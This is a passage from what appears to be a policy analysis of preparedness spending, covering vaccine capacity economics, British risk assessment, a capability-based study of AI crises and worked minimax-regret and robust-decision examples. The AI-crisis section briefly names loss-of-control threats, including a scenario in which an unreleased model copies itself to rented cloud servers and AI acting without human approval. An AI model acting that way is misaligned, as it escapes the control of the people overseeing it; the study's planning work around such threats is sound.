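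The model implies a 9% chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 in the next decade, whereas *Global health 2050* reports a chance of almost 25%. The model's losses correspond to about 240,000 deaths a year, compared with an estimate of 2.5 million in *Global health 2050*.

The model also leaves out pandemics worse than any on record. Glennerster and colleagues capped severity at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year. Removing the cap doubles the expected loss to about $1.5 trillion a year. The cap is a cautious choice for natural diseases, but an engineered pathogen need not resemble any on record. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, lists emerging biotechnologies among the reasons biological threats are growing in *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026).

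### The return on building early

It took about two years from the discovery of Covid-19 to make enough vaccine for 70% of the world's people. Developing the vaccines took 326 days, so more than half of the delay came afterwards. If AI shortens the design stage, production will account for a larger share of the delay.

Glennerster and colleagues considered a programme that would install capacity for 24 billion courses a year before the next pandemic, a third of it for mRNA vaccines. (The World Bank chapter gives the figure in doses, but the paper's unit costs match courses.) The capacity has to be this large because much of it would go to vaccines that fail. The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year to maintain. It would reach 70% of the world's people about seven months sooner than building as fast as possible once the pandemic began.

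In present value, the earlier vaccinations are worth $539 billion and the programme costs $35 billion more than waiting, for a net gain of $504 billion. The cost is low partly because the model assumes that renting the factories to makers of routine vaccines recovers 70% of the expense. If the factories earned no rent, the net gain would still be about $400 billion.

In the model, each platform has a 65% chance of producing a successful vaccine, and there is an 80% chance that at least one does. When a platform succeeds, 30% of its capacity is already set up for a vaccine that works. Another 40% can be switched to one, which takes two months for mRNA and six months for other platforms, and the rest is useless. In the first six months after approval, an mRNA factory therefore produces the equivalent of 3.4 months of full output on average, and a conventional factory produces 1.8. The 1.6-month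 difference comes entirely from faster switching.

These inputs are partly guesses, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. The programme would still be better than waiting unless pandemics were at least 20 times rarer than the model assumes. In the model, a pandemic at least half as severe as Covid-19 comes about once in 65 years, so the break-even rate is about once in 1,300 years. Officials who cannot agree on a probability can probably agree that the true rate is higher. Glennerster and colleagues changed only one assumption at a time. By a rough calculation, the gain would be about $130 billion if, together, pandemics were half as frequent, vaccines could prevent 30% of the harm instead of 50%, and 20% of capacity instead of 30% were set up for a successful vaccine.

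The gain does not rise in proportion to spending, as the next table shows.

| Capacity installed in advance (billion courses a year) | Cost at the start ($ billion) | Net gain over waiting ($ billion) | Extra gain per extra dollar at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 303 | $10.10 |
| 24 | 60 | 504 | $6.70 |
| 45 | 113 | 705 | $3.80 |

The first half of the $60 billion buys 60% of the gain. This strengthens the earlier case for dividing a budget, which assumed that half the spending buys half the benefit. The 60% figure applies to expanding a whole network of factories, not to building a single one.

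A health service can also use the model to estimate roughly what it might pay for readiness. The $539 billion, spread over the years until the next pandemic, comes to about $1.25 a year for each course of annual capacity. This is a global average, and a single country would receive only part of the benefit. Even so, Glennerster and colleagues found that the United States would gain $61 billion from a programme of its own, and Brazil $15 billion.

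### Prototype vaccines for virus families

Factories shorten the wait after scientists have found a vaccine. Researchers can shorten the search itself by developing a prototype vaccine against one member of a virus family and using what they learn if a related virus starts a pandemic. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) proposes taking libraries of such prototypes as far as early clinical trials and keeping factories running in the meantime.

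Choosing a prototype means betting on a virus family, but the prototype can then help against viruses in that family that nobody has listed. Nobody could have listed the virus behind Covid-19 in 2018, but coronaviruses were a known family, and decades of research on them helped scientists develop vaccines in record time.

The World Bank chapter lists prototype vaccines as a research priority but doesn't estimate their return. Glennerster and colleagues suppose that research will have large benefits, as extra capacity does, because both allow people to be vaccinated sooner. The analogy is incomplete because a prototype saves time only if the next virus comes from a family that researchers chose to study.

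The modelling study *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024) estimates that meeting CEPI's goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new virus would have prevented 8.33 million deaths from Covid-19. VaccineNation reports that the figure rises to 11.01 million with more investment in manufacturing and health systems. Research appears to provide three-quarters of the benefit, but the calculation favours it by counting its effect first, so manufacturing is credited only with the deaths that faster development had not already prevented. The study also assumes that the 100-day goal is achievable, which work on prototype vaccines has yet to demonstrate.

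A break-even calculation avoids some of this. CEPI's next programme combines work on the most likely virus families with platforms that can adapt to unknown ones. CEPI puts the cost at $3.6 billion. It has secured $1.1 billion and is seeking the rest. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan cite an estimate that having 1.5 billion courses of annual capacity three months sooner was worth $1.3 trillion during Covid-19. If success saved the same amount in the next pandemic of that size, the programme would need only about a 1.5% chance of success to repay its cost, using the model's figures for frequency and discounting. This assumes the research stays useful until the pandemic comes.

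### Comparing the generic and specific items

The table lists the capacity programme and prototypes alongside two narrower investments. Glennerster, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Social Value of a Universal COVID-19 Vaccine*, estimated the social value of a vaccine that would work against all variants of one virus. Laurence, Moore and colleagues, in *What Role Can Routine Vaccination Play in Pandemic Prevention and Preparedness?*, studied vaccination against mpox.

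| Investment | What it protects against | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Advance vaccine capacity | Any pathogen for which one of the platforms works | $504 billion more than waiting, worldwide |
| Prototype vaccines | Relatives of the viruses studied | No estimate in the World Bank chapter |
| Universal Covid-19 vaccine | Existing and future variants of one virus | $1.5–2.6 trillion more than updated boosters, for the United States |
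| Mpox vaccination | One virus | More than $3 for each dollar spent |

The universal Covid-19 vaccine has the largest value, although it is one of the narrowest investments. This is partly because the virus is already here, so the estimate is not multiplied by a small chance of the virus arriving. The estimate also assumes success in developing a vaccine that scientists have yet to develop, whereas the estimate for capacity allows for a 20% chance that no vaccine works. The figures therefore cannot be used to rank the two investments, but they show that a narrow investment can be excellent when the hazard is certain.

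Factories that can switch products can also make it less valuable to stockpile a particular vaccine. According to *The potential epidemiologic, clinical, and economic value of a universal coronavirus vaccine*, a vaccine against all coronaviruses would save money even if a strain-specific vaccine followed, provided that the strain-specific one took at least two to three months to arrive. The 100-day goal is only slightly longer. If factories and prototypes together could deliver a strain-specific vaccine much faster, stockpiling the broader one might no longer save money.

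Factory capacity and research compete for money, but each makes the other more useful. A factory has nothing to make until researchers find a vaccine, and a vaccine protects few people if nobody can produce it in quantity. Governments can pay for the two in different ways. The World Bank chapter recommends prizes for a product that a funder can describe, such as a vaccine against Lassa fever, and grants for general technologies whose uses are hard to predict. A funder can't describe a vaccine against an unknown disease, so it can't offer a prize for one.

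### When platforms fail and factories decay

The model's 80% chance of finding a vaccine is an average across pathogens, and some viral families are much harder than others. *Viral Families With Pandemic Potential* describes the picornaviruses, which include polio and the most common cold viruses, as spreading efficiently and surviving social distancing unusually well. Vaccines exist for only a few of them. The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, warns that future threats may need something other than mRNA.

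Using several platforms offers some protection because vaccines on the same platform tend to fail together. The World Bank chapter includes an example with six Covid-19 vaccines that were in late trials by August 2020. Choosing the four with the best individual prospects gave a 63% chance of at least one success. Replacing one of them with an mRNA vaccine raised this to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine was less likely to succeed on its own. A ministry might therefore keep some conventional capacity, although it switches more slowly. Glennerster and colleagues fixed the mRNA share at one-third for simplicity, so their model does not show the best mix.

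A factory also has to be working when the pandemic comes. According to *From Global Insights to Local Action*, the World Health Organization (WHO) helped manufacturers in 14 countries to produce influenza vaccine between 2006 and 2016. They reached a capacity of about 900 million pandemic doses a year, nearly a quarter of the world total. Several later cut back, mothballed their factories or closed them because too few people wanted seasonal flu vaccine. Idle factories lose skilled staff, and their equipment deteriorates. Paying for readiness does not guarantee it. During Covid-19, contamination prevented the American company Emergent BioSolutions from delivering on its reserve contracts.

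The world's capacity to make pandemic influenza vaccine still depends mostly on seasonal demand. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* gives WHO estimates of 4.13 billion doses a year in a moderate case and 8.26 billion in the best case. A vaccine against H5N1 bird flu would probably require two doses per person, so a year's production in the moderate case would cover about a quarter of the world's people.

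Inputs, rather than buildings, may limit vaccine production. Shafira and McDonnell (2025) reviewed 17 studies in *What We Know (and Don't Know) About Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity* and found that shortages during Covid-19 often began with inputs such as lipids, filters and the disposable bags used in bioreactors. Filling vials can also hold up production. If every factory needs the same scarce filter, doubling the number of factories may add very little vaccine, and a ministry might do better to stockpile filters.

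Shafira and McDonnell also found that assessments of capacity rarely include how long a factory needs to switch products, although the value of the option to switch depends directly on that time. If an mRNA factory needed six months instead of two, its output in the first six months would fall from 3.4 months' worth to 1.8, the same as a conventional factory's. A government could measure the switching time by paying a few factories to switch products as an exercise, which would cost less than waiting for a pandemic to find out.

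### How far generic capacity reaches

A vaccine factory would not help against a crop disease, a poison in the water supply or an attack on the power grid. Even against an infection it would help late, because meeting the 100-day goal would still leave more than three months without a vaccine. Masks protect less well than vaccines, but they can help immediately and against a wider range of airborne pathogens. The World Bank chapter cites a trial in Bangladesh in which free surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections, confirmed by blood tests, by more than 11%. Hospital beds and emergency power are useful in an even wider range of emergencies, including some disasters unrelated to disease.

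A measure is therefore generic only relative to a class of hazards. An mRNA factory is generic across the viruses its platform can handle, but it is a specific bet among all the dangers a government might face. Ordinary pandemics already justify the expense of building such factories. Among unlisted hazards, only viruses add to the case.

This also limits how useful the residual state is for generic preparedness. A flexible factory and a vaccine stockpile leave a ministry with the same loss from any hazard that is not an infection. If these are the only two options, both have zero regret for such hazards, so adding them leaves the minimax-regret choice unchanged. They can affect the choice once the ministry adds an option that would help against them, such as emergency power for hospitals. Before treating a measure as protection against the unknown, a ministry therefore needs to ask which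 unknown hazards the measure would work against and whether another option covers the rest.

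## Choosing government capabilities for AI-related crises

Defence and emergency planners often use capability-based planning, in which they start from what a government must be able to do in a crisis, such as tracing contacts or isolating a computer network, and check each ability against many scenarios. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied this method to crises that AI causes or worsens, including biological and cyber threats. They borrowed the aim of finding measures that hold up across many futures from robust decision making (RDM), but used written scenarios and human ratings instead of a simulation model.

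They wanted an alternative to what they call "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those that rank highest. Their main example is Britain.

### How Britain selects risks

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to an undated official account of the method, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk must have a credible possibility of occurring within two years to qualify, which generally means evidence of a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year. An attack can qualify without a probability if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable. Officials set aside other risks for later review, including any that they have too little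 evidence to assess.

A likelihood floor removes some hazards before anyone considers how bad they would be. A floor of 1 in 100,000 per year, for example, would exclude a slightly less likely hazard that would kill all 70 million people in a country, even though its expected toll is almost 700 deaths a year.

For new technology, lack of evidence is probably a bigger obstacle than the probability floor of 1 in 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues point to forecasts that put severe AI risks well above that floor, but officials who find the forecasts unconvincing can still set the risks aside. Proof that an attacker has a new capability may come only shortly before the attack.

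*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) says officials now use the two-year horizon only for malicious threats and look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. The guide classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a gradual long-term problem that officials analyse separately from sudden emergencies. Departments must explain how AI could worsen the emergencies on the register, such as cyber attacks, but this approach largely omits sudden emergencies that begin with an AI system.

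The official method also uses likelihood and impact to choose between specific and generic planning. Risks that rank high on both are likely to need specific plans. For risks with limited or moderate impact, officials plan for the consequences that many emergencies share. They use judgement to decide how to plan for severe but less likely risks. Most hazards from new technology would belong in this last group, if they qualified at all.

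### An influenza plan for a coronavirus

Mengesha and colleagues use Covid-19 to show how prediction can fail. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that British risk assessments had, since 2005, described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk. A briefing for the health secretary who took office in 2018 put its annual probability at 3% and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the preparations failed because they did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus.

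The likelihood floor did not cause this failure, since 3% is 3,000 times the floor of 1 in 100,000. Officials had listed a pandemic and ranked it first, but had planned for only one kind. NHS Providers (2024) lists five major flaws that the inquiry found in the risk assessments. The first was relying too much on the influenza scenario, and another was concentrating on coping with the disease instead of preventing its spread.

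Some scientists doubt that the choice of virus was the real problem. Thomas House, a statistician at the University of Manchester, told the Science Media Centre that the claim "we prepared for flu not COVID" made little sense. Another scientist it quoted said the plans had not considered holding back the epidemic while manufacturers prepared vaccines, which made them as unsuitable for influenza as for other viruses. If so, a coronavirus scenario would have helped only by leading planners to consider a different response. This supports starting from capabilities, because the government needed the ability to hold back the spread of either virus.

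The British scenario now covers all five routes of transmission, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The register also includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, with a probability of 5–25% over five years. The old influenza estimate of 3% a year is within that range, at about 14% over five years. Officials assume that up to half the population would have symptoms of disease X, which makes it an ordinary future in Dominitz and Manski's terms, although it looks like a residual state.

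A more general criticism is that preparing for listed dangers can weaken a country against others. Tim Watson, a professor of cyber security, told a parliamentary committee that planners who optimise for specific dangers often "damage general resilience", though he still thought listing dangers was worthwhile (*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, UK Parliament, 2021).

### Scenarios that differ by design

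Planning from a list of capabilities is still biased if the scenarios behind the list are too similar. The United States derived its Target Capabilities List from 15 national scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. To avoid this bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose three yes-or-no axes for each class of threat before collecting scenarios.

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Is access to the AI concentrated? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
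| Concentration of power | Did someone intend the outcome? Was the user authorised? Did the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Did someone intend the outcome? Was the user authorised? Is access concentrated? |
| AI and cyber attacks | Did someone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated? Did the AI act without human approval? |

Three axes give eight combinations per class, and the researchers looked for a scenario for each. They aimed for variety rather than likelihood, and when more than one scenario fitted, they chose the more severe. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations are missing.

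The researchers listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI model. In one scenario, an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Without estimating how likely this scenario is, planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would have to order a shutdown.

For each capability and scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions:

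- Applicable (*A*): does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Deployable (*D*): could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary (*N*): would the response fail without it?

They also give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (*E*) ranges from negligible to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (*X*) range from requiring only money and effort to causing severe harm, such as damage that lasts years after the measure ends. Each scenario has a severity (*S*) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human existence.

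### Five rules and their names

Mengesha and colleagues then rank the capabilities by five rules. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets that rule's condition.

| Rule | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | *A*, *E* ≥ 2, *X* ≤ 2 | Helps without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | *E* = 3, *X* ≤ 2 | Changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
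| Do-no-harm | *E* ≥ 2, *X* = 1 | Helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | *N*, *E* ≥ 2 | Helps and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | *N*, *E* ≥ 2, *S* = 3 | Helps and has no substitute, in existential scenarios only |

A footnote in the paper gives a looser worst-case rule that also counts global catastrophes (*S* ≥ 2), but the pilot results use the rule in the table.

The paper also calls the load-bearing rule "minimax", but both this rule and the "no-regret" rule differ from Savage's minimax regret. Suppose a ministry can fund only one of two capabilities and considers three scenarios. A coordination office would prevent $10 billion of losses in each scenario. A power to shut down data centres would prevent $100 billion in one scenario and nothing in the other two. If preventing $10 billion counts as partly effective and neither capability has severe side effects, the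 office meets the no-regret condition in all three scenarios and the shutdown power meets it in one. But the largest regret is $90 billion for the office and $10 billion for the shutdown power, so the shutdown power is the minimax-regret choice.

Minimax regret compares losses, which a three-point scale cannot provide. The load-bearing rule also sets no limit on side effects. It gives credit for helping in some futures, whereas a no-regret measure, even in the looser sense used in policy writing, is worth having in every future.

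### What the pilot found

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and they rated each of those at most twice. Institutional mobilization (getting public bodies to act) and joint international action ranked at or near the top under most rules.

The decisive-only rule changed the ranking, putting containment of an AI system's deployment first with 0.32 (nine of the 28 scenarios) and dropping institutional mobilization to 0.04 (one scenario). Coordination helps in many crises but rarely changes their course.

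Governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62%, and concentration of power, at 57%. It was 38% for biology and 36% for cyber attacks, where existing institutions could meet some of the requirements.

Mengesha and colleagues also identified four capabilities that existential scenarios call for but global catastrophes do not. These were containing compute (the hardware that AI runs on), models, deployment and infrastructure. They describe these as capabilities that only the worst cases require, but the score of 0.32 for containing deployment contradicts this. Containing deployment was decisive in nine scenarios and only seven scenarios counted as existential, so at least two of the nine were not existential. The comparison left out national crises,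 and the researchers had not rated the severity of the cyber scenarios.

The researchers say they treat the rankings as tentative, with good reason. The four team members who built the scenario library also did the ratings. Mengesha, who designed the study, had already argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) that coordination was the most neglected part of AI governance. Independent raters would better test whether coordination deserves first place.

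### Whether the rules would still agree

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rules still agree in a full study, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. But the rules agree partly because of how they wrote them. Every rule requires a capability to be at least partly effective. Any scenario that meets the decisive-only or do-no-harm condition also meets the no-regret condition, and any that meets the worst-case condition also meets the load-bearing one. A capability that helps in many scenarios therefore has an advantage under all five rules. Agreement between minimax regret and expected value would be stronger evidence, because they use different calculations.

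The ranking also depends on how the researchers divided the capabilities. They counted containment of compute, models, deployment and infrastructure separately. A single capability combining all four would have scored at least as high as the best of them under every rule, except possibly those that limit side effects. Assigning equal probabilities had a similar weakness in the opening example, where splitting one future into two changed the choice.

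Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that counting every scenario equally also introduces the hidden weights that critics found in RDM. They looked for eight scenarios in each class, so each class has roughly a quarter of the influence on the scores, however likely it is.

A full study would involve 1,820 pairings of capabilities and scenarios, and anyone who rated them all would make 9,100 judgements. Mengesha and colleagues tried using language models as raters, but want to check them against experts first. Coordination would probably still rank high, because almost any crisis needs someone in charge. The conflict between broad help and decisive help would probably also remain, since it follows from what coordination and containment do.

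A government could therefore begin by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies and allied regulators, the two inexpensive steps that the paper recommends. The ranking is much less useful for choosing larger purchases because it does not compare costs. A list of telephone numbers and a billion-dollar shutdown system would receive the same externality score if neither did any harm beyond its cost.

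### Capabilities that work only together

Some loss-of-control scenarios in the pilot required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, which may be its most important finding for a budget. Biological scenarios required few, and one scenario, about winning a race to build advanced AI, required none. These counts are minimums, because the other 52 capabilities might also be necessary. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the required capabilities "may effectively hold nothing".

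Ranking capabilities one at a time can waste the whole budget if a response works only when every capability it requires is in place. Suppose one scenario requires capabilities A, B, C and D, another requires A and E, and a third requires B and F. A ministry can afford two capabilities. Ranking them by the number of scenarios that require them puts A and B first, because each is required in two scenarios and the others in only one. Buying A and B would not complete the response to any scenario, whereas buying A and E would complete the response to the second.

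A ministry should therefore compare whole sets of capabilities. With 13 capabilities there are 8,192 possible sets, few enough for a computer to check them all. With 65 there are about 37 billion billion, so the ministry would need a search algorithm. It would also need the cost of each capability and some measure of how much each successful response is worth.

Reliability also matters more. If a response needs 12 capabilities and each has an independent 95% chance of working, all 12 will work only 54% of the time. At 90% each, the figure falls to 28%. A ministry with a small budget might do better to prepare fully for a biological scenario that needs three capabilities than to buy six of the 12 needed for loss of control. This also weakens the earlier case for splitting a budget.

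However, the evidence that capabilities are useless alone is weak. The necessity question allows only yes or no, though a flawed response could still save many lives. The researchers also told raters to assume that any earlier capabilities a measure depended on were missing. For example, if raters assumed that the government had poor detection and still found containment partly effective, then containment has some value without good detection.

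An exercise could test this more directly. Britain already runs national crisis exercises and reviews 23 response capabilities. Organisers could remove one capability at a time from a simulated crisis and see how much worse the outcome became. They could also simulate two crises at once. *Are we ready?* (House of Lords National Resilience Committee, 2026) criticises British plans because they address one emergency at a time. Mengesha and colleagues' ratings have the same limitation, because they cannot show when two crises would compete for the same staff.

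### Resilience as a national advantage

Capabilities can depend on each other even when different organisations own them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) of RAND warns that a company may hesitate to protect itself from AI accidents if less careful companies' failures could still harm it. Jackson is writing about competition between countries, and argues that a country that limits the damage from AI could overtake one that develops advanced AI first.

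Jackson compares four futures. AI brings large benefits in all of them, but the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption range from small to much larger than the benefits. In an illustration of the two middle futures, a country that adopts AI later than the leader but has 5% lower costs eventually overtakes the leader in both.

How long the more resilient country takes to catch up depends on how close the costs are to the benefits. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year, and the more resilient country starts five years late but has 5% lower costs. If the leader's costs are $90 billion a year, the second country catches up about 16 years after the leader started. If they are $50 billion, it takes 105 years. If the leader's costs exceed the benefits, the 5% saving gives the second country a net gain only when the leader's costs are below about $105 billion. Above that level, both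 countries lose money, though the second loses less.

The illustration therefore does not show that resilience is the better investment in every future, and Jackson does not claim that resilience is equally valuable in all four. The illustration also does not show what the 5% saving would cost to achieve.

Jackson's practical proposals require less information. Power and water companies could keep manual controls in case an AI system becomes untrustworthy. Businesses could limit how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour. These measures would work whether the cause was an attack, a software error or an AI system pursuing its own goals, so planners don't need to know which is most likely.

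Some of Jackson's measures would also improve the capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues list. Data centre operators often cannot easily tell which customer's AI is causing trouble, so they might have to shut down the whole centre. If they could isolate that customer, containment would do less damage to everyone else and could meet the no-regret condition in scenarios where its side effects would otherwise be too severe.

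### Crises missing from the library

As in RDM, organising scenarios by traits gives planners some protection against crises that nobody has listed. But Mengesha and colleagues took every scenario from published sources, so the library contains only dangers that someone had already described. Combinations of traits that are missing from the library would be a good place to look for others.

The library is also weighted towards futures in which AI advances quickly. The researchers compared it with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030. Every scenario could occur in at least two of them, so the researchers call the list of capabilities no-regret under the government's own uncertainty. But a measure that is useful in two of the five worlds could waste money in the other three, and most of the scenarios do not fit "Slow Burn", the world with the slowest progress.

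A government could reduce that risk by choosing capabilities that also help in emergencies unrelated to AI. Manual controls for a water system would be useful after an ordinary software failure, and a lead institution with tested contacts could help in many kinds of crisis. A system for shutting down AI models has few other uses, so its value depends much more on whether the crises in the library are possible.

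## A worked example: one budget ranked by four methods

Generic preparedness did well in some of these cases and badly in others, but the cases differed in their hazards and costs as well as their methods. Applying all four methods to one budget removes most of those differences. The numbers are invented, and they are round so that readers can check the arithmetic.

A health ministry has $10 billion, which it can keep or spend on one of three plans: preparing for hazard A, preparing for hazard B, or generic preparedness. Hazard C stands for any hazard the ministry has not listed. At most one of the three hazards will occur, and each would do $100 billion of damage to an unprepared country. Preparing for A or B removes 90% of the damage from that hazard and none from the others. Generic preparedness removes 50% of the damage from any hazard.

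The table shows each plan's loss in billions of dollars, including the cost of the plan, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | No hazard | A arrives | B arrives | C arrives | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 100 (80) | 100 (80) | 100 (40) | 80 |
| Bet on A | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 110 (90) | 110 (50) | 90 |
| Bet on B | 10 (10) | 110 (90) | 20 (0) | 110 (50) | 90 |
| Generic preparedness | 10 (10) | 60 (40) | 60 (40) | 60 (0) | 40 |

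### Minimax regret

Minimax regret ranks generic preparedness first by a wide margin. The unlisted hazard, C, does not affect this result, because deleting its column leaves every figure in the last column unchanged. Each bet's largest regret is 90, which occurs when the other named hazard arrives and the ministry could have bought the bet against it instead.

For the same reason, generic preparedness would still rank first if it removed only 20% of the damage, with a largest regret of 70. That threshold is too low, because the ministry could also divide its money between the two bets. If half the money buys half the benefit, an even split removes 45% of the damage from either A or B, so generic preparedness has to remove more than 45% to rank first. At 50% it does, and no other way of dividing the money lowers the largest regret.

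Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that when a planner can divide money freely, the number of futures that determine the answer is at most one more than the number of amounts the planner chooses. Here the ministry chooses an amount for each of the two bets and gives the rest to generic preparedness, so at most three futures can matter, and only A and B do. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities this way often rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few futures.

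The ranking also depends on the estimates of damage. Generic preparedness leaves half of the damage from A and the bet on A leaves a tenth, so the regret of generic preparedness is 40% of the damage A would do. Once that damage exceeds 225, this regret exceeds 90 and the bet on A ranks first. An advocate could therefore win the whole budget for the bet by raising the estimate from 200 to 250.

The unlisted hazard, C, can reverse the ranking again. With A's damage at 300, generic preparedness has a largest regret of 120. If C arrives, the bet on A loses more than generic preparedness does, and the difference is half of C's damage. Generic preparedness therefore returns to first place once C's damage exceeds 240. The ministry has no evidence about whether it would.

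Suppose the ministry puts C's damage at 600 but doubts that C belongs on the list. The bet on A then has a regret of 300 if C arrives. Dominitz and Manski would multiply this regret by C's degree of membership. If A and B have a membership of 1, generic preparedness wins when C's membership is above 0.4, because 0.4 × 300 is 120.

The threshold stays at 0.4 even if the ministry knows only that C's damage lies somewhere between 0 and 600, because the rule uses the largest regret in the residual state. For the same reason, it stays at 0.4 if generic preparedness might be useless against C but might also remove half the damage. The threshold moves only when the ministry lowers its estimate of the most damage that generic preparedness could remove. If that were 25% of C's damage, the membership would have to exceed 0.8, and at 20% or less C could not put generic preparedness ahead at any membership.

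Anderson and Zachary suggest another way to soften the list, in which the planner sets bounds on how likely some futures are compared with others. The planner then calculates each choice's average regret under every set of probabilities within those bounds, and picks the choice whose worst average is smallest. In this example, the bet on A has an average regret of 120 if C has a 40% chance and A has a 60% chance. Generic preparedness therefore ranks first unless the ministry is confident that C is less than two-thirds as likely as A. Some officials may find that ratio easier to judge than C's membership of the list.

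### When someone withdraws a plan

Now let A's damage be 200 and C's 100 again. The largest regret is 80 for generic preparedness and 90 for the bet on A, so the ministry chooses generic preparedness. Then the only manufacturer of a vaccine against B withdraws its offer. Generic preparedness becomes the best available plan against B, and the largest regret of the bet on A falls from 90 to 50. The ministry switches to the bet on A, although B is as dangerous as before and the ministry would not have bought the vaccine anyway.

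This reversal happens whenever A's damage is between 125 and 225. Splitting the budget reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. With A's damage at 200, the ministry would put 31% of the budget into the bet on A while the vaccine against B was on offer, and 62% after it was withdrawn. The rest would go to generic preparedness in both cases.

Anderson and Zachary describe how Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to choose network projects each year. They warn that firms could exploit the rule when it is used to choose among their proposals. They prove that adding an option with suitable costs can make any existing option win, provided that existing option beats all the others in at least one future.

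The ministry can check whether an added proposal could make one of the other three original plans overtake generic preparedness. In the first table, none could. Losses cannot fall below zero, so the regret of generic preparedness cannot exceed 60, its largest loss, and the other plans already have regrets of at least 80. With A's damage at 200, generic preparedness could lose as much as 110, and it is no longer protected from being overtaken.

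The ministry only needs to check proposals that are the single best plan for at least one future, because no others can change how the remaining plans rank. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this property among its axioms for a version of minimax regret. The ministry could also compare each plan with the median plan in each future instead of the best one. Anderson and Zachary find this method harder to manipulate with one extreme proposal. With A's damage at 200, it ranks generic preparedness first with or without the bet on B. An official could still shift the median by submitting several proposals.

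### Robust decision making

A robust decision making (RDM) study would vary the effectiveness of generic preparedness, the figure the ministry has least reason to trust. Suppose all damages are back at 100 and generic preparedness could remove 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the damage. Combining these five values with four possibilities (no hazard, hazard A, hazard B or hazard C) gives 20 futures. The ministry counts a loss above 70 as failure.

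| Plan | Futures with a loss of 70 or less | Where the plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Generic preparedness | 14 | Any hazard arrives and generic preparedness removes only 10% or 30% of the damage |
| Bet on A | 10 | B or C arrives |
| Bet on B | 10 | A or C arrives |
| Do nothing | 5 | Any hazard arrives |

These counts are not probabilities, so the example does not imply that generic preparedness has a 70% chance of success or that a hazard will arrive three times out of four. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of RDM, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) argue that ranking plans by such counts treats the futures as if they were equally likely. They think analysts who count sets of probabilities may be able to avoid this objection, since none of those sets has to be the true one. The objection is harder to avoid when counting futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

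Instead of counting futures, the ministry can compare two chances. All the plans pass if no hazard arrives. If one does, the bet on A passes only when the hazard is A, and generic preparedness passes only when it removes at least 40% of the damage. Generic preparedness is therefore more likely to pass than the bet on A if the chance that it removes that much damage is greater than the chance that the hazard is A. The 20 futures imply chances of 60% and 33%, but only because of how the analyst constructed them. If the analyst had tried effectiveness values of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, generic preparedness would have passed in only 8 futures, fewer than either bet.

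Doing nothing ranks first if we count the futures in which each plan is best, instead of those in which it is good enough. It is the only best plan in five futures, while each of the three ways of preparing is the only best plan in four. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two ways of counting to voting systems. Counting only the best plan is like letting each voter choose one candidate, which can split the vote between similar candidates. Here the futures with a hazard are split among the three ways of preparing, which lets doing nothing come first. Counting every plan that is good enough is like letting voters approve several candidates, and it puts doing nothing last.

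In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the purpose of RDM as improving decisions rather than predictions. By that standard, the last column of the table is more useful than the counts because it shows what the ministry could repair. For example, splitting the money evenly between the two bets limits the loss from A or B to 65, so the plan passes in 15 futures, one more than generic preparedness. But the split offers no protection against C, and if the ministry tightened its limit to 60, the split would pass in only 5 futures, while generic preparedness would still pass in 14.

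A more promising repair is to design the ministry's capacity so that it can be improved after a hazard arrives and scientists have identified it. This addresses the futures in which generic preparedness removes too little of the damage. Real-options valuation can estimate how much the ability to make those later improvements is worth.

### Info-gap analysis

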